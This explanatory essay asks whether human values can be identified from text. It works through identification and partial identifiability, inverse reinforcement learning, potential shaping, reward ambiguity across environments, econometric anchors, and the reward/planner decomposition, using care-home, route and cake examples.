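# Can human values be identified from text?

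## What it means to identify values from text

A person's values are whatever makes some outcomes matter more than others to that person. Other people can't observe these values directly, so they infer them from what the person does, chooses, praises and complains about, and only a small part of that ends up in writing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn chiefly from writing. Developers train them to predict how passages continue in an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. Researchers who want such systems to act in keeping with human values, an aim called value alignment, have reason to ask whether a learner that sees only text could infer the values of the people behind it, or whether people with different values would have produced the same text.

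Whether human values can be identified from text depends first on the text, and only then on the learner. If two people with different values would write exactly the same things, no learner, however capable, can tell them apart by reading. Economists call this an identification problem.

### From values to the written record

People's values, together with their beliefs, habits and mistakes, lead them to make choices and judgements. For example, a woman takes one job and turns down another, and thinks that her brother treats their mother badly. People write some of this down, in letters, reviews, forum posts and court files, but leave most of it unwritten. A learner that reads the text has to work back from it to the choices and judgements, and from those to the values.

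Values are a *latent variable* in this chain, a quantity that nobody observes and that one must infer from its effects. Temperature is also latent, but we can measure it with a thermometer because each temperature produces a different height of mercury. Inference becomes a problem when the effects are a *lossy projection*, a mapping that sends different originals to the same image. For example, a coin held edge-on to a lamp casts the same shadow as a short rod. Moving the lamp would help distinguish them, but a sharper photograph of the same shadow would not.

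Some inferences go wrong only because there is too little data, which is called *estimation error*. For example, a learner that has read ten reviews by one person may misjudge her taste, but would do better with a thousand. A failure of identification remains however much data of the same kind the learner gets. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) takes this distinction from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that the analyst already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, as if from an infinite sample, and asking what is still unknown. Only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can settle what is left.

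The available text can also have a *coverage gap*, meaning something it could record but rarely or never does. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives the example of emergencies. Few people face them, so observed choices tell us little about what people want in them, yet they may matter a great deal morally. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a training set that rates outcomes with happy people highly and outcomes with pointless suffering poorly. Nobody thought to include machines that merely imitate happiness, so a system might conclude that happy-looking, human-shaped objects are what matters. Soares would like a system to notice which dimensions its data don't cover and ask about them. He expects this to be hard, because the system might spend weeks asking about things like wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers might lose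 interest long before it asks whether brains matter.

More of the same kind of text won't fix a coverage gap or a failure of identification. But a coverage gap can be fixed if someone writes down what is missing. Much of the dispute over whether larger models and more text will suffice depends on which problem people consider the main one, since only estimation error is sure to shrink as text accumulates.

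### A worked example: comfort and dignity

An old man moves into a care home. The move matters to him for his comfort and his dignity, and it has a score for each. Everyone who writes about the move, including the man, reports only how good it was overall, which is the sum of the two scores.

They write 4 whether comfort is 3 and dignity is 1 or comfort is 1 and dignity is 3. Suppose each report is also off by about a point in a random direction. The average of 100 reports is then off by about 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01, so the estimation error shrinks toward zero as reports accumulate. But the average approaches 4 in either case. A learner that starts with odds of two to one on (3,1) over (1,3) still has odds of two to one after a million reports, because each report is equally probable under both pairs.

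The reports still carry some information about comfort. If neither score can be negative, a total of 4 means comfort is between 0 and 4. Comfort is then *partially identifiable*: unlimited data narrow it to a set of candidates without picking one. The total is fully identifiable. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition that covers both cases. It treats what the analyst observes and what the analyst wants to learn as two functions of the underlying state of affairs. The wanted quantity is identifiable if it is the same in all states of affairs that yield the same observations. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) applies the same idea to economic models: two structures are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of data, and a function of the unknowns is identifiable if it has the same value in all equivalent structures.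 We can therefore identify something about a person's values even when we can't identify them as a whole.

Now suppose one person writes that the man's comfort was 3. Then his dignity must have been 1. Apart from any noise in it, this one sentence of a new kind lets us work this out, which a million sentences of the old kind could not.

Whether anyone needs the sentence depends on what they want to know. Suppose the man's family wants to compare the move with staying at home, which would have been worth 3 overall. The move scores higher, 4 to 3, whichever pair is true, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison. Now suppose the care home cuts its staff, and residents lose half their dignity.

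| True scores (comfort, dignity) | Overall report | Report of comfort alone | Worth after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

With the first pair he should stay in the care home, and with the second he should go back to his own home. The family had all the information it needed in the old situation, but not in the new one.

### The vocabulary of decision problems

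Formal work on inferring goals replaces the two scores with a richer object. The standard set-up is the Markov decision process. The world is in one of a finite number of states, an agent takes an action, and the world moves to a next state, perhaps partly by chance. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step and is the usual formal stand-in for goals. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, or the probability of each action.

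Steps follow one another, so one needs a way to add up rewards over time. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now and as 8.1 two steps from now. The discounted total for a whole course of events is its return,

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

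where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

To learn a reward function from people, one also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the reward function leads to what they do. Perfect optimality is the simplest choice, and people obviously fall short of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common replacement, noisy or Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

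$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 4 and 3, she chooses at random when $\beta = 0$, picks the better one about 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$, and does so more than 99% of the time when $\beta = 5$. Under this model, people make large mistakes less often than small ones, which seems roughly right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nonetheless think the model inadequate, because random noise doesn't capture people's systematic errors, such as misjudging small probabilities, weighing losses more heavily than gains, and responding to how a choice is framed.

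*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour and such a model. *Preference learning* does something similar with choices between pairs of options.

### Groups of values that the data cannot separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out the general form of the comfort and dignity example for reward functions. It treats a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Every possible reward function belongs to exactly one group, and this sorting is called the invariance partition of $f$. A sound learner with enough data ends up in the group that contains the true reward function, but the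 data don't determine where in that group it ends up. In the care home, $f$ is addition, and each group is the set of all pairs with the same total.

Anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous about the reward function as the data are. If a quantity depends on the reward function only through $f$, then two reward functions with the same $f$ must agree on that quantity. Suppose that text depended only on choices, like a purchase log rewritten as prose. Values that lead to the same choices would then lead to the same text, so the text would be at least as ambiguous as the choices. The same applies to a model trained only on the text. Its answer about what the old man cared about cannot depend on a difference that isn't reflected in the text. The model may still give an answer, but its choice among values that would produce the same text comes from biases in the training procedure.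 If that choice is right, it is right by luck or because those biases happen to suit human beings.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward function is used for. Let $g$ be what one wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$, meaning that every reward function in a group gives the same result. "Is the move better than staying at home?" meets this condition, but "Would it still be better after the staff cuts?" does not. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied are good enough for computing an optimal policy, as long as the agent will act in the same environment that the data came from. This is a reason not to treat every ambiguity as a defect, but the reassurance is fairly narrow, since people mostly want a system to know their values so that it can handle situations they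 have not dealt with themselves.

The theory also suggests combining sources as a remedy. When neither of two sources contains all the information in the other, the two together leave less ambiguity than either does alone. For example, infinitely many combinations of scores fit reports of the total, and infinitely many fit reports of comfort, but only one combination fits both. Skalse and colleagues observe that most of the usual sources seem to be ambiguous in similar ways when the environment stays fixed, so combining them helps less than one might hope. They suggest collecting data from several environments.

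These results assume unlimited data, generated exactly as the learner supposes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The groups are therefore an upper bound on what a learner could extract if its behavioural model were correct.

### What authors mean by "values"

So far the target has been whatever the reward function stands for. Researchers differ about what that is, and many don't say. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. They report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is not much better than chance given how lopsided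 the answers were. The sample also grew out of four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, so it was likely to lean towards preferences. Still, the finding fits how the main methods work. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a score to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

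Even the word "preferences" has several meanings. Gabriel distinguishes *revealed preferences*, which a person's behaviour shows, from *informed preferences*, which the person would have if rational and well informed. He distinguishes both from a person's objective interests, and from values in the sense of beliefs about what is good and what one ought to do. A gambler's behaviour reveals a preference for the casino that he might not have if he were rational and well informed. The choice of method often determines which of these is identified, even when nobody has made that decision deliberately. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) associates IRL with revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases with informed preferences.

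Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that identifying preferences of any sort is not enough, because people construct preferences out of reasons and values. On their account, someone facing a choice evaluates the options in several respects, trades these off where possible, and then decides. A utility function represents the outcome of the trade-off but not the evaluations behind it. Their example is a person who must choose between a democratic country where severe poverty threatens and a materially secure one without political freedoms. There may be no fact about how much freedom is worth how much security to this person. If so, the addition in the care home example was a large assumption, because for some people there is no total. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines values as criteria that people use in their choices and care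 about for their own sake, whereas preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and goals are often just strategies for pursuing a value.

Psychologists tend to mean a survey profile when they talk about a person's values. *AI and My Values* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework, partly because its values stay fairly stable over a person's life. Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. A profile is a convenient target because it is a short list of numbers, and a researcher can check a guess at it against the person's own answers. This check has limits. According to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a profile characterises agreement with one chosen reference, and stated positions need not predict what people choose in a concrete situation.

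In the most demanding sense, a person's values are what they would endorse on reflection. The philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined values as exactly those things that we would tend to value if the conditions for valuing were ideal. Nobody has lived under ideal conditions, so the written record can only provide evidence from which to extrapolate these values. Reflection may also have more than one endpoint. Participants raised this possibility in a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about learning a utility function that captures what humans care about. A person who hears one convincing moral argument and misses another might settle on different life goals than if they had heard the second and missed the first. In that case, the problem isn't with the written record, because there is no single set of values to identify until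 someone specifies the conditions of reflection more closely.

A text can easily be enough to identify one of these targets but not another. We might be able to estimate someone's survey scores to within a point or two from ten years of her diary and still know very little about what she would endorse after hearing every good argument.

### What text has that silent behaviour lacks

The result about inherited ambiguity applies in full only if text is determined by choices alone, and most text isn't. People also write about why they did things, what they regret, and where they think they went wrong, so their values can affect their writing directly as well as through their choices. Suppose two women take the same well-paid job, and one writes that she wanted the money while the other writes that she did it to please her parents and wishes she hadn't. A log of their choices would not show this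 difference.

Even casual remarks carry information about a person's values. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes a robot that has gone to charge in the kitchen. Its owner might say that it should have gone to the living room, which is evidence that the owner prefers an action the robot didn't take. Or the owner might mention that they don't like finding it in the kitchen.

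In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) model two kinds of remark, instructions and descriptions, in a mushroom-picking task. Mushrooms have features such as colour and spots, each feature has a weight, and a mushroom's reward is the sum of its weights. A speaker who knows the weights can give one of nine instructions (such as "pick that one"), which convey part of a policy, or one of 30 descriptions (such as "blue is bad, minus 2"), which convey part of the reward function. In simulation, instructions work better when the listener has one supervised choice to make, but descriptions overtake them as the number of later, unsupervised choices grows, because a fact about blue mushrooms carries over to patches that neither party has seen. Speakers can also warn of a poisonous mushroom that nobody present has touched, whereas a listener relying on observation could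 learn of the danger only if someone were poisoned.

However, the set-up relies on the generous assumptions that the speaker knows the true rewards, wants to help, and uses words exactly as the listener does. Few people whose writing ends up in training data were trying to teach a learner what they value.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to interpret evidence that people did not intend as teaching. They treat almost any human act as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, which is often unstated. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have done nothing. Shoes lined up by the door show that somebody thought the effort worthwhile. For a sentence, the options are the other things the speaker could have said, and the learner also needs a "grounding function" that translates each sentence into the courses of action it describes.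 Both the options and the grounding function are assumptions, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner which gets an unstated set of options wrong may draw worse conclusions about the reward. This is a serious risk with text, because a reviewer of care homes who never mentions dignity may not care about it, or may feel that it has no place in a review.

Testimony, then, also needs a behavioural model. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant proposed learning first from what people say about how they want their lives to go. Another replied that this assumes people may be mistaken in everything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go, but thought this was better than most assumptions about human error and could work. The proposer was less sure, and said he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

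The care home example shows the effect of such a mistake. Suppose one man's true scores are 1 for comfort and 3 for dignity, and he honestly reports 4 overall and 1 for comfort. Another man's true scores are 3 and 1, but he is a stoic who always understates his comfort by two points, so he also reports 4 overall and 1 for comfort. The sentence about comfort no longer separates the two cases, and a learner can tell the men apart only if it knows about the stoicism. It might discover this from what the nurses write, or from the man's remarks about a bed that everyone else finds luxurious, provided that it can trust the nurses and the other guests. Observing behaviour without words would not be enough, because a 2018 theorem shows that even a complete record of what a person does fails to separate the person's goals from their errors.

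## Proofs about inferring goals from rational behaviour

This section covers how much behaviour reveals about the values of someone who makes no errors, or whose errors follow a known rule. A reward function represents the person's values, and the learner knows the behavioural model and can observe unlimited behaviour. Even under these near-ideal conditions, one person's behaviour in one environment doesn't identify the reward function.

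Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem formally and described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the reward depends only on the current state. The agent then collects the current reward whatever it does, so it only has to choose where to go next. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

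for every state $s$ and every action $a$. Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the return the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards if it keeps to the policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition in a few lines.

Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes both sides zero, so any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell excluded such solutions by picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This convention is reasonable, but the observed behaviour doesn't justify it. For example, a perfectly consistent person who slightly prefers tea to coffee orders tea just as often as one who can't stand coffee, so we can't tell from their orders how strongly each prefers tea.

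### Potential shaping

Some of the reward functions that fit are much harder to dismiss than zero everywhere. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward function

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential shaping*. It adds to the reward the discounted potential of each state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of each state it leaves. In the discounted return, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has potential zero, only the potential of the starting state is left, and every course of action has the return $G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$. The returns of all the agent's options shift by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

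For example, an agent at A can go to C directly, for a reward of 0.6, or through B, for a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Let $\Phi(B) = 5$ and let the other potentials be zero. The reward for the step from A to B then becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the reward for the step from B to C becomes $1 - 5 = -4$.

| Reward function | A to B | B to C | A to C | Long route, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Long route, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
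|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shaped | 4.5 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the long route is worth 0.9 under both reward functions and is better than the direct one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the direct route is better under the true reward function (0.6 to 0.5), but the long route is better under the shaped one (2.5 to 0.6), whose rewards are still those calculated for $\gamma = 0.9$. A learner that had inferred the shaped function from behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$ would therefore give bad advice to someone who had become less patient.

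The two reward functions describe very different people. Two students, for example, might enrol on the same degree instead of taking a job straight away. One is indifferent to being a student and wants the profession at the end, while the other is thrilled to be admitted and miserable to graduate. Anyone who talked to them would notice the difference, but their choices are the same.

Engineers add extra rewards to help a system learn faster, but want to avoid changing what it ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell studied shaping for this reason in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The paper proves that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy. Conversely, it proves that any other change, apart from rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes something about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version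 of the result in 1975.

### Moving rewards between outcomes

The second ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes. *Successor-state redistribution* raises the reward for some outcomes and lowers it for others so that the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose a patient can have an operation with a 50% chance of curing her, or take a drug that is certain to be worth 4 to her. A cure is worth 10 to her and a failed operation is worth 0, so the operation is worth 5 on average and she chooses it. Her choice is equally consistent with a cure being worth 2 and a failed operation 8, because these also average 5.

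Now suppose a new technique raises the chance of a cure to 90%. The operation's true value is 9, but its value under the learned reward function is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2.6$, so a system that relied on that function would choose the drug even though the operation had become much better. The patient's choices don't rule out a preference for a failed operation. A human reader would reject that possibility because of what she already knows about patients.

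Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. If an action's odds differ between the old environment and the new one, some redistribution under the old odds will give that action any chosen expected reward under the new odds. For instance, if a cure is worth −126.25 and a failure 136.25, the operation still averages 5 at even odds but is worth −100 at a 90% chance of a cure. A small change in the odds is enough, but shifting the expected reward far then requires enormous rewards. If we know that both outcomes are worth between 0 and 10, the operation must be worth between 1 and 9 at a 90% chance of a cure, and between 4.9 and 5.1 at a 51% chance. Even a rough idea of how much outcomes can matter to people therefore limits the error when circumstances change only a little.

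Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the reward is then the same for every outcome. Several of the positive results below make this simplification. It is harmless while the probabilities of the outcomes stay fixed, but those probabilities often change, and people care how things turn out.

### How much each kind of agent reveals

An agent's behaviour reveals the least about its goals when it always acts optimally. The behaviour shows which actions are best in each state but not by how much. In the route example, the agent would always take the long route whether the direct route was worth 0.6 or −1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that a change to the agent's rewards can be detected from its behaviour if and only if it changes which actions are optimal in some state. A learner that sees only the paths the agent takes also learns very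 little about the states the agent avoids.

Noisy agents reveal more about their rewards than optimal agents do. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the long route 57% of the time if the direct one gives a reward of 0.6, and 71% of the time if the direct one gives no reward. A learner that knows $\beta$ can calculate the difference in value between the routes from these frequencies. Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity then consists exactly of potential shaping, successor-state redistribution, and the rewards of any steps the agent can never take.

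The same holds for *maximum-entropy* agents, which maximise their return plus a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable. They also choose better actions more often, but unlike Boltzmann-rational agents they take their own future randomness into account when they judge what an action is worth. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits such an agent. Choose any function $v$ of the states, and

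$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

is a reward function for which the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal and $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The weight on the bonus is $\lambda$.

A policy contains too few independent numbers to determine the reward function. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The other 10 are the values of the states, which the agent's behaviour doesn't constrain. An action may be attractive because it is rewarding now or because it leads to a good state, and we can infer only the total of the two from behaviour.

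### Several environments and several people

Changing how much the future counts while keeping the reward the same can separate these two parts. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect choices, because it adds the same amount to every step.

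If $\Phi(B)$ is unknown in the route example, the long route is worth $0.9\,\Phi(B) + \gamma\,(1 - \Phi(B))$. This is 0.9 for any $\Phi(B)$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, but $0.5 + 0.4\,\Phi(B)$ when $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose a second, noisy agent has the lower discount factor, and its choice frequencies show that the long route is worth 0.1 less than the direct one. The long route is then worth 0.5 to this agent, so $\Phi(B)$ must be zero. But the two agents' choices still reveal nothing about a bonus for leaving A, because an agent gets it on either route. Cao and colleagues' condition rules out examples like this one, where some difference in rewards never affects a choice.

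The agents' discount factors also need to be far enough apart. If the second were 0.89, the long route would be worth $0.89 + 0.01\,\Phi(B)$, and an error of 0.01 in the estimated difference would shift $\Phi(B)$ by 1. With 0.5, the same error shifts it by 0.025. Cao and colleagues warn that real estimates always contain some error, so an application needs to meet the conditions for identification by a wide margin.

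Changing the environment alone works for Cao and colleagues only because they attach rewards to actions, not outcomes. Suppose the road towards B now leads straight to C, and taking it earns no reward under the true reward function. An agent with the true reward function switches to the direct route. If the shaped agent's 4.5 was a reward for setting off along the road, it still takes the road, and we can tell the two agents apart. But if the 4.5 was a reward for arriving at B, the shaped agent no longer gets it and also switches. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies to this second case. With an unchanged discount factor, potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, so observing more environments can't reveal the shaping.

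Observing a single agent can be enough to infer its goals if it faces a deadline. At the last step, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards and a known final payoff. Comparing these choices with earlier ones separates the effect of immediate rewards from that of future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove this for rewards that don't change over time, provided that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and that its actions lead to sufficiently varied futures.

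*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns the condition on two agents into one that a computer can check. The test uses a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments, with two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains, is one less than its number of columns. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states each, the matrix had 36 columns and its rank was always 35, so the condition held every time.

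Random environments are a favourable case, though. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough if the state includes something that no one's actions affect, such as the weather or a market shock. Adding a reward for sunshine to the true reward function would change no decision, because no decision affects the weather. A woman who can't leave a rainy town may carry an umbrella, but her actions don't show how much happier she would be if it rained less.

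In such cases we can still aim for something weaker than full identification. The learned reward is good enough for a new environment if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward than the earlier experts did. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. After four experts, each acting under different winds, adding more experts did not narrow down the reward function any further. The learned reward was still wrong, but it produced an optimal policy for winds that none of the four had faced.

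Assumptions about the form of the reward can also make up for limited behaviour. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. With this assumption, the firm's behaviour identified the weights exactly. For human values, nobody has a comparable list of quantities that is known to be complete.

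All of these results require the learner to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the learner doesn't know them. In a toy environment with two experts, each pair of discount factors that the researchers tried had a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

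The proofs also assume that all the experts share one reward function, which is a strong assumption. It rules out the possibility that two people behave differently because they want different things, rather than because their circumstances differ. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time, but this avoids the problem only if the changes don't alter what the person wants.

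### The same problem in econometrics

Economists have worked on these questions since the 1970s because they want to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change how they make decisions when the rules they live under change. A statistical summary of how investors trade today may therefore not predict how they would trade under a new tax, but we might be able to predict this if we knew what they want.

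In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, each option has a payoff that depends on the state, plus a random amount that the decision-maker sees and the economist doesn't. In a well-known example from 1987, John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who looked after a fleet of city buses, decided when to replace their engines. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with the usual distribution for the hidden amounts, dynamic discrete choice models and the maximum-entropy model predict exactly the same behaviour. It can therefore be impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a person always picks the best option given their private circumstances or deliberately varies their choices.

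Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that behaviour in these models determines the payoffs only up to potential shaping. They also proved that the ambiguity disappears if we know the payoff of one action, called the *anchor*, in every state. Kang explains the argument in three steps. First, the choice frequencies show how much better or worse every other action is than the anchor. Second, the anchor's known payoff gives an equation with only one solution for the value of each state. Third, subtracting the future part of each action's value leaves its immediate payoff. In Rust's example, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost is part of the model.

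Economists often set the anchor's payoff to zero when they don't know it. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true for behaviour in the observed setting, but the choice of anchor can affect predictions in other settings. In the route example, suppose we set the payoff of the step from B to C to 0 when its true payoff is 1. To explain the behaviour at $\gamma = 0.9$, the step from A to B must then have a payoff of 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the long route is still worth 0.9 in this model, so the model predicts that the agent will take it, but the true agent would go directly. The error comes from setting the anchor to 0, an assumption the original data could not have contradicted.

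Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential instead of declaring it. *Adversarial IRL* trains one program to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's, using a score made up of a reward term and a potential term, and trains the imitator to fool that program. Kang shows that the score recovers the reward itself only under four conditions. The reward must depend on the state alone, actions must have deterministic outcomes, the environment must be sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training must reach an exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

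### Recent results

Much of the work since late 2025 concerns how to estimate what is identifiable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The error itself shrinks by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in data, as it did in the care home example. But their measure counts errors more heavily in directions where the data are more informative, and a change in the weights that has no effect on behaviour doesn't count as an error at all. The fast rate therefore doesn't make any more of the reward identifiable.

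In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to select one reward function from all those that fit the observed behaviour, and prove how quickly one can estimate it. They state that the rule picks a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity about which reward function is the true one.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) also choose a normalisation first and then study how errors carry over to a new environment. The obvious method estimates the reward from the old environment and then treats it as fixed, so any error in it goes straight into the new policy. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels most of this effect when the errors are small, and did better in a simulator of sepsis treatment. With unlimited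 data, however, the two methods give the same answer, which can be wrong if the normalisation is wrong.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, loosen the behavioural model by using a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, instead of assuming a particular pattern of noise. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Suppose a cook's menu is at most 1 point worse than the best menu for his guests' tastes. This rules out any account of their tastes on which some other menu would be 2 points better. A second cook with a different menu rules out further accounts, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of candidates.

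Kim and colleagues prove that the set of candidate reward functions can shrink to those under which the truly best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody demonstrated anything close to that behaviour. The demonstrators have to cover enough of the alternatives, and the limits on how far they fall short have to be tight enough to exclude the wrong candidates. On some data, this approach comes arbitrarily close to the right answer while standard methods remain wrong by a fixed amount. This is encouraging because the people we can observe rarely behave optimally. But it is hard to know how far someone falls short of their goals before knowing the goals, and a limit that is too strict may exclude the true reward function. A reward function under which everything is equally good also satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues need an extra criterion to avoid choosing it.

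### From observed behaviour to text

Cao and colleagues' learner observes the agent in every state infinitely often and counts how frequently it takes each action. Text provides a much less complete record of behaviour. People write about only some of the things they do, seldom mention the options they passed over, and write more often about unusual events than ordinary ones.

This selection matters because the inference depends on frequencies. Suppose a woman has the true reward function from the route example and takes the long route on 57% of days. In her diary, she mentions one in ten of her trips by the long route but only one in a hundred by the direct route. The diary then contains 13.5 mentions of the long route for each mention of the direct one. A learner that treated these as her choice frequencies would conclude, with $\beta = 1$, that the long route is better by 2.6, when the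 true difference is 0.3. Uneven reporting adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two reporting rates to the estimated difference, and a longer diary doesn't reduce this error. To correct it, the learner needs to know how she decides what to write down as well as how she decides what to do.

Text describes people in a wider variety of circumstances than any laboratory could create, including famine and plenty, many systems of law, and lives with decades or only days left. The positive results need this kind of variety, but they also need everyone involved to share a reward function. When a medieval farmer and a modern one act differently, their reward functions may differ as well as their circumstances.

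Text may be more useful as a source of anchors. Magnac and Thesmar's result requires one known payoff per state, which behaviour can't supply but a written statement might. If the student on the long route wrote how much graduating was worth to her, on the same scale as her other choices, we could work out what being admitted was worth to her from whether and how often she enrolled. Similarly, the woman in the rainy town could write how much she minds the rain.

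Interpreting such a sentence still requires a behavioural model, as it did for the stoic's in the care home example. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behaviour, since a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science.

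## Proofs about inferring goals when people make mistakes

Without an error-free model of human behaviour, a learner doesn't know what a person wants or how well they pursue it, and observes only the combined effect of the two.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner turns the reward function into the person's policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and contains all of their skill, ignorance and bias. The learner knows the whole policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. A pair is *compatible* with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

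Suppose a woman orders cake every night at a restaurant that also serves fruit. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | −1 | Cake |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 1 | Fruit |
| Orders cake out of habit, whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

The creature of habit in the last row would order cake whatever its reward function. The proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem needs only this idea. For any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy from every reward function, so every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

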